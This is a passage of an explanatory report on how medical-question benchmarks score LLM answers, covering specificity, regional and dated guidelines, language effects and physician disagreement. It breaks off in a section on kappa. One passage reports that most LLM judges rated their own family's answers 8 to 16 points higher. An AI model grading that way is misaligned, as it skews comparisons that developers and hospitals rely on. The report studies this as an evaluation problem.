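Scores that compare meanings rather than words are not much more reliable. For *BANTMEDQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,804 medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted on Facebook, and general practitioners wrote the reference answers. On the English version, BERTScore put the small open model Gemma 4 E4B slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, at 46.7 to 46.1, but human raters gave Gemma 50 and Gemini 74.

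An LLM judge came closer on that pair but went wrong on another, rating GPT-5 Mini nine points above Gemini 3 Flash when the human raters put it 13 points below. The researchers had given the judge the reference answer but not the patient's question. This may have contributed to the error, since without the question the judge had little basis for deciding whether extra advice was relevant.

### Answer lists at several levels of detail

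Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed storing several correct answers to each question, ordered from the finest to the coarsest. They named the method GRANOLA, from "granularity of labels". One of their questions asks where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. The first level of the list contains "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", the second could contain "London" and the third "UK". Scoring takes two steps:

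1. Find the finest level that the answer matches, and call its position *i*. An answer matches a level if its F1 with any entry there is above a fixed threshold.
2. Calculate two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any level and 0 if it matches none. Informativeness is e^(−λ(*i* − 1)), or 0 if there is no match.

The researcher chooses λ, which sets how quickly credit falls as answers get vaguer. If λ is 0.5, an answer earns 1 at the first level, 0.61 at the second and 0.37 at the third. If λ is close to 0, "UK" earns almost as much as "Barbican Centre".

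Yona and colleagues used a language model and short descriptions from the Wikidata database to write such lists for 12,452 factual questions, with an average of 2.9 answers each. They checked the lists for 124 questions by hand and found every answer true, though a few were out of order. A few others were trivial, meaning that anyone could have given them from the question alone, such as "Earth" for where somebody was born.

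A list for the pneumonia question might be "amoxicillin", "a penicillin", "an oral antibiotic". With λ at 0.5, the vague answer "an oral antibiotic" would score 0.37, up from 0 with a one-word reference. But the full British regimen still has an F1 of only 0.2 with "amoxicillin" and shares no words with the other two entries. At any threshold of 0.2 or higher, it matches nothing and scores 0, below "an oral antibiotic", even though it is specific enough for a pharmacist to fill.

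This happens because the coarser entries are all less detailed versions of the most detailed answer on file, so the list never includes anything finer. This does little harm for birth dates, where the day is the natural finest answer. Prescriptions have no such limit. After giving the dose and duration, a doctor can specify capsules or liquid, whether to take the medicine with food, and when to come back if the fever persists.

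A benchmark writer could store the full British regimen as the most specific entry and "amoxicillin" as the second. The British answer would then earn full credit. The American answer, "amoxicillin 1 g three times daily", has an F1 of 0.53 with the full regimen and 0.29 with the single word, so it would earn full credit at a threshold of 0.5, as if it were the British dose, and nothing at 0.6. The tenfold overdose would match the most specific entry at either threshold. GRANOLA's ordered list is a good idea for medicine, but it needs a better way of matching answers to entries than word overlap.

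Yona and colleagues also tested whether a similarity score could replace the lists. They used BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two texts are in meaning, to compare answers with the original, most detailed reference. Answers that matched that reference averaged 0.83. The score barely separated answers that were correct only at a coarser level, which averaged 0.28, from wrong answers, which averaged 0.26.

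### Grading how close a diagnosis comes

Diagnoses often fall just short of a reference or go slightly beyond it, and researchers have long graded them on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. A common one is the Bond score, which rates a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of illnesses that a doctor considers possible:

- 5 if the list contains the exact diagnosis
- 4 if it contains something very close
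- 3 if it contains something closely related that might have helped
- 2 if it contains something related but unlikely to help
- 0 if nothing on it is close

There is no score of 1. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a study published in *Science*, used this scale to grade OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024. They gave it 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2021, and two physicians scored its lists. The result depended heavily on where the researchers drew the line:

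| Rule for counting a case as correct | Cases counted |
|---|---|
| The exact diagnosis is first on the list | 52% |
| The exact diagnosis is anywhere on the list | 78.3% |
| The list includes at least a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis | 97.9% |

The last two rules differ by 28 cases. Under the loosest rule, the model failed only three of the 143. An epocrates synopsis for doctors, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), attributes the rise to "near-miss" diagnoses, which suggests answers that were almost right, but the category also includes diagnoses that were only potentially helpful.

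*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, prints some of the lists. One patient had a skin infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. The older model GPT-4 listed several other bacterial skin infections, including streptococcal and staphylococcal ones, and scored 3, which would count as a success under the loosest rule. Yet *Erysipelothrix* resists vancomycin, which doctors often use for serious staphylococcal infections, so a doctor who relied on that list could choose an ineffective treatment.

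On the same case, o1-preview listed anthrax first and the right infection third. It scored 5 because the score depends on which diagnoses are in the list, not on their order. A model that lists more diagnoses therefore has more chances of a high score.

Two other answers both scored 5, although one was less specific than its reference and the other was more specific. The first reference was "Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver", a rare disease in which immune cells build up in the organs. The model answered that the disease was in the lung and had spread outside it, but didn't name the liver. The second reference was a type of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle. The model named the right type and added that it was "clinically amyopathic", meaning that the patient's muscles showed little or no weakness. Both scores seem fair for the diagnosis, but the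 scale doesn't record whether the added detail was true.

The researchers also graded the model's choice of the next test. A plan scored 2 if it was nearly identical to the one in the published case, 1 if it would have helped or reached the diagnosis by another test, and 0 if it was unhelpful. Of 136 plans, 87.5% scored 2, 11% scored 1, and 1.5% scored 0.

Closeness scales depend on the raters' judgement. The two physicians gave the same score to 84% of the *New England Journal* lists. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.66, where 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance and 1 means that they always agree.

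In another part of the study, o1 and two attending physicians (senior doctors) each listed diagnoses for 76 real emergency patients at three stages of their care. The same two raters, who didn't know which lists came from the model, gave identical scores to only 54% of 911 lists. Brodeur and colleagues counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success here. When patients first arrived and staff knew least about them, o1 succeeded in 67.1% of cases and the two physicians in 55.3% and 50.0%. The same rule applied to all three, so the comparison is more reliable than any single percentage.

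### Instructions for judges

Instructions to an LLM judge can deal with specificity directly. For MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues gave physicians and models the same marking guide. An answer is correct if it is accurate and complete, and correct synonyms and more specific terms also count as correct. It is incorrect if it contains a medical error, covers only part of the solution, or lacks a necessary specification. The guide includes worked examples:

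| Question | Reference | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vitamin is important for blood clotting? | Vitamin K | Phylloquinone | Fat-soluble vitamins |
| Which organ produces insulin? | Pancreas | Pancreatic islets of Langerhans | Gland in the abdominal cavity |
| Which blood type is the universal donor? | O negative | O Rh-negative | O |

Under these rules, both amoxicillin answers to the pneumonia question should be marked correct and "an oral antibiotic" incorrect. The mark for "doxycycline" would depend on the rater, because the guide presents the reference as orientation and tells raters not to use it as a marking key.

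The first example shows how a more specific term can be inaccurate. The guide gives phylloquinone as the chemical name of vitamin K, but it is only one form, vitamin K1, and the body also uses vitamin K2 for clotting. The answer is still good enough for an exam, but it would be false to say that "only phylloquinone" helps blood clot.

The guide also leaves raters to decide which specifications are necessary. The Rh type is clearly necessary in a blood type, since O-positive blood can harm a patient who is Rh-negative. It is less clear whether an answer to "what would you prescribe?" needs a dose. One rater could fail "amoxicillin" alone as incomplete, and another could accept it because the question seemed to be about the choice of drug.

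In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge answers to a test in nine languages. The judge saw the question, an expert-checked reference and the model's reply, and scored the reply from 1 to 5 on five scales, with higher scores always better. It scored completeness and deviation against the reference, and agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and potential harm independently of it. It was told not to penalise correct and relevant information "solely because it is absent from the reference answer", but to penalise additions that were wrong, misleading, irrelevant, or unsupported in a way that mattered clinically.

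HealMed's scheme separates two faults that F1 combines, because missing content lowers the completeness mark and bad additions lower the other four. Averaging the five marks combines the faults again. A judge might give "an oral antibiotic" 2 for completeness, since it is too vague to be reliably useful, and 5, 5, 4 and 4 for the rest. The average is 4.0 out of 5, although no pharmacist could fill a prescription that vague and MedQADE's raters would mark the answer wrong. HealMed's scheme suits long answers to patients' questions, where an omission is often minor, but MedQADE's rule is better for prescriptions.

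#### How well judges matched physicians

On MedQADE, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority view almost as closely as a typical physician did. Philipp and colleagues compared each of the ten physicians with the majority view of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.694 against the majority view of all ten, and the other eight judges ranged from 0.616 down to 0.327.

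Judges also tended to favour their own model's answers. Four of the five scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. Differences of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar systems.

These results don't show that judges can assess extra detail. The models had to fill each gap with a single word or short term, which left little room for a dose or a duration, and kappa measures agreement across all the answers, not just the more detailed ones. HealMed's answers were longer, and its judge matched experts less consistently. Experts and the judge both marked 45 replies in each of three languages. Chen and colleagues compared the marks using a coefficient that equals 1 when two sets are identical, and got 0.77 for Thai, 0.56 for Chinese and 0.11 for Japanese.

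In both Chinese and Japanese, the experts and the judge differed most on the mark for deviation from the reference. In Japanese the experts averaged 4.76 and the judge 3.71. The judge may have penalised harmless departures despite its instructions, or the experts may have been lenient. The study had 45 replies per language, too few to tell which. Developers of a benchmark that relies on such instructions should therefore check the judge's marks against clinicians' marks in each language it covers.

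### When the extra detail is wrong

The main objection to crediting more specific answers is that each extra detail is another claim that may be false. For example, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when a man named Mark Bils was born, and got March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The year was right each time, but the correct date was December 1.

They found the same pattern across their test with two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Accepting coarser answers raised its scores by only about five points, because it usually gave a detailed answer even when the detail was wrong. They then drew several answers to each question and had a language model report only what the answers had in common, so the three birthdays would become "1958". With this change, accepting coarser answers raised the scores by nearly 20 points. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and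 common prescriptions are easier to learn than facts about obscure people, but a model can still name the right drug with the wrong dose.

Ignoring details beyond the reference is a poor scoring rule, and so is marking the whole answer wrong for any error. Suppose system A answers each treatment question with only a drug name, such as "amoxicillin", and names a suitable drug 95% of the time. System B chooses drugs equally well but also gives a dose and a duration, each of which is right 90% of the time. If the marks ignore everything beyond the reference, both systems score 95%, and B loses no marks for wrong doses. If any error makes the whole answer wrong, and the errors are independent, B scores 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. A scores higher only because it left out the dose and duration, so this rule encourages developers to build systems that say less.

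The better approach is to mark the two parts separately. The reference can support the part that matches it, and the surplus needs its own check against a guideline. For the pneumonia question, a grader could proceed as follows:

1. Split the answer into the drug, the dose and the duration.
2. Compare the drug with the reference and credit it if they match.
3. Look up the rest in the guidelines that apply to the patient, and record whether they support it, conflict with it or don't mention it.
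4. Report the result for the reference part and the result for the surplus as two numbers.

System B would then score 95% for its drugs and 90% for each added detail, so a hospital could see both how useful the extra information was and how often it was wrong. The answer with the tenfold overdose would get credit for the drug but fail on the dose. It would still be unsafe as a whole, so credit for the drug must not make up for the wrong dose. The penalty for a dangerous detail should depend on the harm it could cause.

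The third step is to check the regimen as a whole. Suppose the answer is "amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for three days". The dose is the British one for adults, and three days is the shortest course that the American panel suggests for patients who are already stable. A grader who checked the dose and duration separately could pass both, but no guideline supports the combination. The patient would take 4,500 mg in total, compared with 7,500 mg on the British regimen and 9,000 mg on a three-day course at the American dose.

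Graders could sample several answers from the same model, as Yona and colleagues did, to see which details to check first. If every answer names the same drug but the dose varies, the dose deserves attention. Variation alone doesn't show that a dose is wrong, because answers that alternate between 500 mg and 1 g may reflect two sound guidelines.

Checking the details that go beyond the reference takes work that reference-based evaluation was meant to avoid. Software can do some of it, but not reliably. In the audit of claims about European heart guidelines, fewer than half of the contradictions the checker flagged were real. LLM judges also tend to mark every answer. MedQADE's raters could abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. On the hardest questions, the typical physician abstained on about 14% of answers, while the two judges that agreed best with the physicians never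 abstained. Clinicians would have to review at least the details the software flags and those the guidelines don't mention.

Benchmark writers can reduce checking by stating how much detail they want. If the question is "Name the first-choice drug," then "amoxicillin" is a complete answer, and a grader can ignore an added dose unless it is dangerous. If the question is "Write the prescription," the reference must include the dose and duration, and "amoxicillin" alone is incomplete.

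## Questions that leave out the country, the date or the patient

A question is underspecified if it leaves out a fact on which the right answer depends. The pneumonia question leaves out several, including the country, any allergies and the result of a virus test. You can test whether a missing fact matters by trying two plausible values for it and seeing whether the defensible answers change. The pneumonia question needs a country because the usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg in Leeds and 1 g in Chicago, but the carpal tunnel question doesn't, because the nerve is the same in both cities.

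Patients often leave out details, partly because they don't know what a doctor would need. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real conversations between people and chatbots, describes a patient who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic. Medical benchmarks generally supply all the details at the start. When a question is vague, such as "What should I take for a headache?", models often reply with generic advice or a list of options with caveats, according to *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026). They can also assume the missing details without saying so. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that users rarely know what information a model lacks, so they can't tell whether a confident answer is based on facts or a guess.

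If missing facts caused most of the disagreement between good answers, benchmark writers could remove most of it by adding a line or two to each question.

### What stays open when the facts are filled in

Two results suggest that missing facts often explain why a question has several defensible answers. When American doctors checked the MedQA exam questions, they found missing information in 3.8% and more than one right option in only 0.7%. In stomach cancer, up to 30 of the 38 mismatches between Watson for Oncology and the tumour board in Incheon involved treatments that were routine or insured in one country but not the other. Neither result is conclusive, because exam writers try hard to leave only one right option, and a comparison between a program trained in New York and a Korean hospital was bound to make country look important.

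Specifying the country, date and patient narrows the pneumonia question to one standard answer in some cases but not others. If the patient lives in England, has no allergies and is asking in December 2026, doxycycline is ruled out and the standard answer is amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days. If the patient lives in the United States, amoxicillin 1 g and doxycycline both remain defensible. Two American societies can also disagree in the same year about the same patient, as they do about a 60-year-old with an HbA1c of 7.4%.

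More detail about the illness often won't settle a question based on a conditional recommendation, because the choice depends on what the patient wants. Stating the patient's preference in the question tends to give the answer away. For example, "She has early breast cancer and wants to keep her breast. Should she have a lumpectomy or a mastectomy?" tests very little. Many patients have no settled preference until a doctor has explained the options, so a good reply at that stage explains them.

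Patients with several diseases can get conflicting advice even when a question describes them fully. Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, wrote 76 fictional patients with up to three conditions each, and gave every model each patient's diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values and country of residence (Türkiye). In a typical case, a patient has obesity and advanced kidney disease, and the protein intake that preserves muscle during weight loss exceeds the limit for failing kidneys. Two guidelines for kidney disease itself set different protein targets, so the researchers accepted anything from 0.55 to 0.8 g per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 39 to 56 g for a 70 kg patient. Where a guideline left a choice open, a dietitian picked the value to use.

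Stating the country and date in a question removes much of the disagreement between countries and between editions of a guideline. It does little to settle disagreement where guidelines leave the choice to the patient or where guidelines within one country conflict. The details also help only if the model uses them.

### Thirty scans and a preference for American advice

Bazerbachi and colleagues tested what models do when nobody mentions a country, using their 30 brain and spine cases in which an American guideline contradicts a foreign one. The models were OpenAI's GPT-o3 from the United States, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. The first prompt only described the patient and asked about imaging. Later prompts told the model to use a named guideline, and the researchers tried both the American and the foreign one for each case. They also tried letting the models search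 the web and attaching the full text of the guideline. Two neuroradiologists, one of them a trainee, judged whether each reply followed the guideline. They agreed on 93% of ratings and settled the rest by discussion.

| What the model received | What the researchers counted (out of 30) | GPT-o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case in English | Sided with the American guideline | 27 | 27 | 27 |
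| The case in French | Sided with the American guideline | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| The name of the American guideline | Followed it | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| The name of the foreign guideline | Followed it | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| The name of the foreign guideline, with web search | Followed it | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| The name and full text of the foreign guideline | Followed it | 27 | 26 | 24 |

When a question names no country, following the American guideline is reasonable because the advice is defensible for an American patient. But the score then depends on which country's guideline is used as the reference. The same 30 English replies would score 90% against American references and at most 10% against the foreign ones.

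The real errors came when the prompt named a foreign guideline, which the models failed to follow in about two cases out of three. They did much better when given the guideline's text, so they could mostly apply foreign advice but couldn't reliably recall it. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, did worse still, following the named guideline in 15 of 30 cases when it was American and one of 30 when it was foreign.

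Bazerbachi and colleagues blame the training data, which is mostly in English and, in medicine, disproportionately American. The French and Chinese models' preference for American advice supports this explanation, but outsiders can't check it because companies don't publish their training data. The test was small, with thirty cases, and the researchers queried the three main models in March and April 2025.

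### The same patient in two countries

Google researchers found a smaller but persistent gap in newer models. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, worked from BMJ Best Practice, a reference that doctors consult while treating patients. Its publisher issues separate American and international editions, and the researchers used 82 topics on which the two differ. They built the test with Gemini models in three steps:

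1. One prompt compares the two editions and lists differences in tests, thresholds, drugs or doses, ignoring wording and units.
2. Another prompt checks each difference against both texts and keeps it only if a clinician would make a different decision.
3. The model then writes a patient whose details fall exactly where the editions diverge, with one reference answer for each edition.

This produced 731 pairs of cases. In one pair, the patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. The American edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for nearly everyone with type 2 diabetes aged 40 to 75. The international edition follows NICE, which recommends routinely offering one when the risk is 10% or higher, so the reference answer for the British version of the case is not to start one.

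Seven Gemini models answered both versions, and the prompt always stated where the patient lived. An LLM judge graded the replies on a four-point severity scale, and the score was the share of replies that got the top grade. The models scored 11.1 percentage points lower on the international versions, at about 58% compared with 69% on the American ones (estimated from the reported gains). Adding the matching edition to the prompt raised the averages to 77.0% for the international cases and 82.4% for the American ones, narrowing the gap to 5.4 points. Web search added 4.2 points to the international score and made almost no difference to the American one.

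Naming the country helped less than one might hope because the models sometimes changed only their vocabulary. In some international cases, they mentioned NHS pathways or calling 999 but still applied American thresholds. Supplying the wrong country's edition lowered scores below their starting level, so the models do follow the text they receive.

Gemini models wrote these cases, answered them and graded the answers, which may have inflated the scores. Physicians had checked the grading model on other cases, but not on the regional ones. Each reference also gives a single answer, which can exclude other defensible ones. NICE tells doctors not to rule out a statin for someone below the 10% threshold who has an informed preference for one, so a reply that recommended a statin to the British woman after discussing it with her could be defensible and still fail.

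#### Editions nine months apart

The same researchers compared American editions from December 2025 and September 2026. BMJ had revised 283 of the 354 topics, and Gemini flagged changes that would alter a decision in 140 of those. If Gemini was right, about 40% of all the topics had at least one outdated recommendation within nine months.

One study tested models on 630 cases about revised medical advice. In one case, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Under the earlier American rule, doctors started drugs for such patients at a risk of 10%. A 2025 guideline introduced a new risk calculator and lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he now qualifies. The lower threshold accounts for the change, because the old calculator also put his risk above 7.5%, at 8.1%. On average, the models gave the current advice in 70.9% of cases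 without help. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised text added 15.0.

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 questions whose answers in systematic reviews, which pool the available studies, had changed over the years. The models matched the older answers better than the latest ones. A benchmark with old reference answers and undated questions can therefore reward outdated answers.

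Adding the original year to each question makes it mainly a test of memory for dates. Few patients need to know what doctors should have prescribed in 2019. Models also do much worse on such questions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) changed the year in questions about guidelines so that an earlier edition became correct, and accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidelines. Models may absorb old advice without learning which year it belongs to.

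### An Indian chatbot and an American rubric

A rubric can also depend on assumptions about the country. A Mumbai charity runs Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and reproductive health, for women in a poor community. Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (*Beyond the Rubric*, 2025) asked it 330 single-turn questions from HealthBench. It answered 244 and declined 86, some because they concerned places such as Egypt or Germany and others because they needed specialist knowledge. HealthBench's automatic grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores. Two of the researchers, both familiar with the local setting, then read the answers to find out why.

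One question was "Can I breastfeed in public what are the laws?" The chatbot Myna Bolo replied that India has no law against it, that people generally accept it and that a shawl gives privacy. The criterion required American legal protections and the differences between countries. Asking for those differences is reasonable when a question names no country, but singling out American law isn't. The rubric also left out the fact that the chatbot serves women in India and could answer for them.

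When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, the chatbot suggested fish sold in Indian markets, such as rohu, katla and pomfret, and lost marks because it was graded against an American list. That list's advice to avoid high-mercury fish such as shark would still be useful in Mumbai, since people on that coast eat shark. A better criterion would require the answer to name low-mercury fish that the woman can buy and warn her about high-mercury fish she might buy.

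Another user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" The chatbot read "48" as hours and explained when heavy bleeding needs care. The rubric treated it as the woman's age and required an explanation of bleeding around the menopause. Myna Bolo was designed for women before the menopause, so its reading was sensible, but the message doesn't show which was meant. A reply could cover both readings in two sentences, and a fair criterion would accept either one if the reply stated which it used.

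Some of the lost marks were fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and was crying every day asked about therapy, medicines and home remedies. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to see a doctor. It lost marks because the criterion required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs need a prescription in India and that a chatbot shouldn't suggest them. But she had asked about medicines, and the chatbot could have told her that effective ones exist without prescribing any.

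The study gives examples but doesn't count how many low scores were undeserved. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) examines how well HealthBench's criteria apply in another country, Japan. Of 5,000 criteria examined, 1,956 (39%) applied directly, 2,855 needed adjusting and 189 didn't apply at all. The conversations transferred much better. People in different countries ask similar questions, but what counts as a good answer varies more.

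### Should the answer change with the language?

Researchers who build multilingual medical tests disagree about whether a model should give the same answer in every language. Bui and colleagues reviewed the arguments on both sides. Supporters of consistency hold that medical knowledge doesn't depend on language, so a Hindi answer that differs from the English one is probably a mistake, and medical mistakes can kill. They can cite a study in which Chinese prompts led models to underestimate the severity of depression compared with English prompts. Most builders of multilingual tests assume consistency without arguing for it, because they translate the questions and keep the original answers.

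Supporters of adaptation reply that guidelines, available drugs and ideas about illness differ between communities, so a translated answer can be wrong for its reader. They cite the Indian chatbot and work showing that models default to Western treatment in places where many patients rely on traditional medicine.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a medical answer should rest on current science regardless of language (consistency) or reflect the medical approaches of the culture to which the language belongs (adaptation). At least 75% of anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States chose consistency, as did 61% of language-technology researchers on average. Of the six groups of medical and language-technology respondents, only the German medical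 group showed a statistically significant difference from an even split.

The question left out the country, which may explain part of the split. A German doctor who thinks a patient in Vienna and a patient in Boston should get different advice could still choose consistency, because the survey asked only about language. Language doesn't reliably show where someone is. Bui and colleagues note that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires.

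Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested how a model responds when the language of the question is its only clue to the patient's country. The patient was a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the case 30 times in each of six languages, then repeated the test with an added sentence placing the patient in the United States.

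| Language of the prompt | Sent to the emergency room, no country stated | Sent to the emergency room, United States stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. Wong concludes that it infers the country from the language and follows that country's customs, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. Place matters, because an English prompt about a patient in Tokyo produced an emergency referral only 7% of the time. But the six figures in the right-hand column range from 40% to 97% for the same patient in the same country, so the language must also affect the advice in some other way. Wong tested one model on one case and did not have doctors judge which advice was right.

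Wong proposes that a model should base how it communicates on the language and what it recommends on the location. This settles much of the dispute, because two patients with the same illness in the same Berlin clinic should get the same treatment whether they write in German or Turkish, while a patient in Ankara may properly get a different one. The Turkish diet study suggests that good models can do this. It stated the patient's country in both languages, and none of the five commercial models it tested covered significantly less of the checklist in Turkish than in English.

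Some answers should stay the same in every country. *Does Country Matter?* (2026) asked two models to screen people for chronic kidney disease and varied only the country named in the prompt. Some results changed, and the pattern didn't follow known differences in disease rates or health care. These changes were errors, because naming a different country in the prompt doesn't change how well a person's kidneys work.

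The remaining cases depend on the patient's beliefs, such as a preference for herbal treatment. A model can ask about these beliefs, and it shouldn't infer them from the language of the question. Nobody has yet tested whether patients do better with consistent or adapted answers, and according to Bui and colleagues, no benchmark separates questions that need a consistent answer from those that need an adapted one.

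### Scoring when the place or date matters

#### Naming the guideline and the date

Adding "according to NICE's 2025 guideline" to the pneumonia question makes the reference answer fair, but it changes what the question tests. Patients don't name guidelines, and models are poor at matching advice to its source. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains a conversation written around each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. Eight models recognised the recommendation in 71% to 90% of conversations but gave the right guideline title in only 4% to 30%. A model could therefore know the British treatment for pneumonia and still fail because it didn't connect that treatment with NICE. Attaching the guideline's text removes this difficulty, but the question then tests how well the model reads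 the text.

Stating the place and date without naming the guideline is usually better. A real system could have details such as "a patient in Leeds, December 2026", and the model still has to work out which advice applies.

#### One reference per region

Once a question names the place, the benchmark needs a reference that fits that place. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their roughly 1,000 criteria for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes with citations to Japanese sources, a specialist accepted or rewrote each one, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The specialists rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Some changes were simple, such as replacing a foreign emergency number with 119, Japan's ambulance number, but others needed medical judgement. In a question about cough syrup, swapping in the Japanese product's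 name would have penalised a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients from the original.

The researchers then graded 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. Where the wording of a criterion had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts changed. Grading the same answers twice changed 7.3%, so the adaptation itself changed roughly 10%. The ranking of the models changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.817, which means that about 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped places. A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but not for judging whether a particular answer is safe in Japan.

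Regional references take a lot of work, since these 79 conversations are under 2% of HealthBench and cover one country. They also go out of date, so each one needs a date and someone responsible for checking it. Most importantly, a single reference per region can still fail defensible answers. An American reference of "amoxicillin 1 g" would fail an answer of doxycycline, which American guidelines also allow, so each region needs a list of accepted answers wherever its guidelines allow a choice.

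A test doesn't need stored reference answers if local doctors rate the replies. In Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, nurses in Kenya wrote the cases, the models were prompted to use local guidelines where appropriate, and six Kenyan family physicians rated the replies without knowing who had written them. One of their 11 scales covered cultural, regional and resource-specific factors. This keeps foreign assumptions out of the marking, but the doctors have to rate every new model's replies, and they won't always agree.

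#### Accepting any current guideline

If a question leaves out the country and nobody can recover it, the fairest approach is to accept any answer that a current guideline supports. For the pneumonia question, both amoxicillin answers and doxycycline would get credit, but ciprofloxacin would not. Göz and colleagues did something similar for protein by accepting a range of intakes. That range also includes 0.7 g per kilogram, which lies between the two guidelines' targets, but such a small difference is unlikely to matter much.

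The weakness of this rule is that a system loses no points for ignoring where its users live. In the 30 imaging cases, a model that always gave American advice would score 100%, so the score would be no use to a hospital in Lille. The rule should therefore apply only to questions that omit the country. If the question places the patient in Britain, an answer that only American guidelines support needs some other justification.

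#### Crediting an answer that asks or states its assumption

A doctor who received the pneumonia question by email would probably ask about allergies before prescribing. A model can do the same, or state its assumptions: "If you are in Britain and not allergic to penicillin, the usual treatment is amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days." Readers can then tell whether the answer applies to them.

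The difficulty is that models could earn credit by hedging. "It depends on many factors, so please consult a doctor" is true of almost everything. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) notes that few tests check whether the missing information could still change the conclusion, and that check is how a grader could tell a useful question from an empty one. For the pneumonia question, a grader could proceed as follows:

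1. List beforehand the missing facts that would change the answer, such as the country, a penicillin allergy and a positive virus test.
2. Credit the reply for asking about one of these or stating an assumption about it, and give nothing for questions about the patient's height.
3. If the reply goes on to recommend a treatment, check that it is right under the stated assumption.

A reply that gives the British regimen and mentions Britain and penicillin would earn credit for both the treatment and the handling of missing facts. One that gives the same regimen without mentioning either could earn credit only for the treatment. The penalty for an unstated assumption should depend on what happens if it is wrong. A patient who gets the other country's dose of amoxicillin will probably be fine, but a patient with a severe penicillin allergy who takes the drug could die.

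This method takes more work than storing a one-word answer, because someone has to decide which facts matter. A test with a single exchange also can't show whether a model would use the reply to its question, so the benchmark needs a simulated patient who can answer. Asking first isn't always right, either. If the patient with pneumonia is confused and struggling to breathe, the model should tell someone to call an ambulance before it asks which country the patient is in.

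## Why physicians disagree when they grade answers

Even with lists of accepted answers and regional references, someone must decide whether a particular reply meets the standard. Benchmarks use doctors to mark replies directly or to check an LLM judge, and the doctors often disagree. In the marks released with HealthBench, doctors who read the same reply against the same criterion disagreed more than a fifth of the time.

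Doctors can split like this even when they would treat the patient the same way. Suppose a rubric for the pneumonia patient includes the criterion "explains when to seek urgent help", and a reply ends with "see a doctor if you aren't getting better". Two doctors who would both prescribe amoxicillin can disagree about whether that is enough, because one wanted a mention of breathlessness or confusion. Conversely, a doctor in Leeds and a doctor in Chicago may prefer different drugs but agree that a reply stated a dose. Their preferences affect the marks only if the criterion covers the choice of drug, as "recommends a first-choice antibiotic" does.

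Doctors can also disagree widely when they classify patients rather than grade answers. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians used the same European guideline to sort 30 written cases into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Their agreement with the reference classification, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. No clinician placed a patient two classes away from the reference.

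### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who pass most replies will often agree by luck. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

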